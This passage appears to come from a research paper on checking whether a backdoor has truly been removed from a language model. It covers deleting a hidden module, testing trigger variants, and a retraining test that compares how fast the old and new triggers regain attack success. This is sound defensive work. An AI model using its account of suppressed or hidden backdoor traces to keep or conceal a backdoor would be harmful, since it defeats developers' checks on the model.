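If a backdoor is a hidden module, the defender would have to find a set of components that passes the four tests, delete it, and show that the model now answers triggered prompts as a clean model would, with its ordinary abilities unchanged. The defender should keep testing through some further training, in case another component takes over or a suppressed one recovers. A method that only trains later layers not to respond to the module's signal disables the backdoor without removing it.

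On the single-function view, a backdoor has no separate part that removal could leave behind, so it can remain in only two senses. Either some untested input still produces the payload, or a small change to the weights would bring it back. To check for the first, the defender has to test the whole triggered region, including fragments and rewordings of the trigger and any other working strings that a search finds, and compare the results with those of a clean model. Such testing could not rule out a signature backdoor, but poisoning usually produces less exact triggers. To check for the second, the defender can retrain the model on a few poisoned examples and measure how quickly the payload returns.

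Language models need a stricter version of this retraining test than image classifiers do, because they can pick up a new backdoor from very few examples. A clean copy would show how much of the speed is normal. Without one, the defender could use the cleaned model as its own control and compare the old trigger with new ones of similar length:

$$A(k) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}(k) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}(k)$$

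Here $k$ is the number of poisoned examples in the retraining, and each trigger gets its own copy of the model. In an invented example, 20 examples bring the old trigger back to 80% but bring new triggers only to 15% on average. The difference of 65 percentage points would be a trace of the old backdoor, even if the model had passed every earlier test. A difference near zero is harder to interpret if the defence trained the model to answer correctly when the real trigger was present, because that training could slow relearning and hide a remaining trace.
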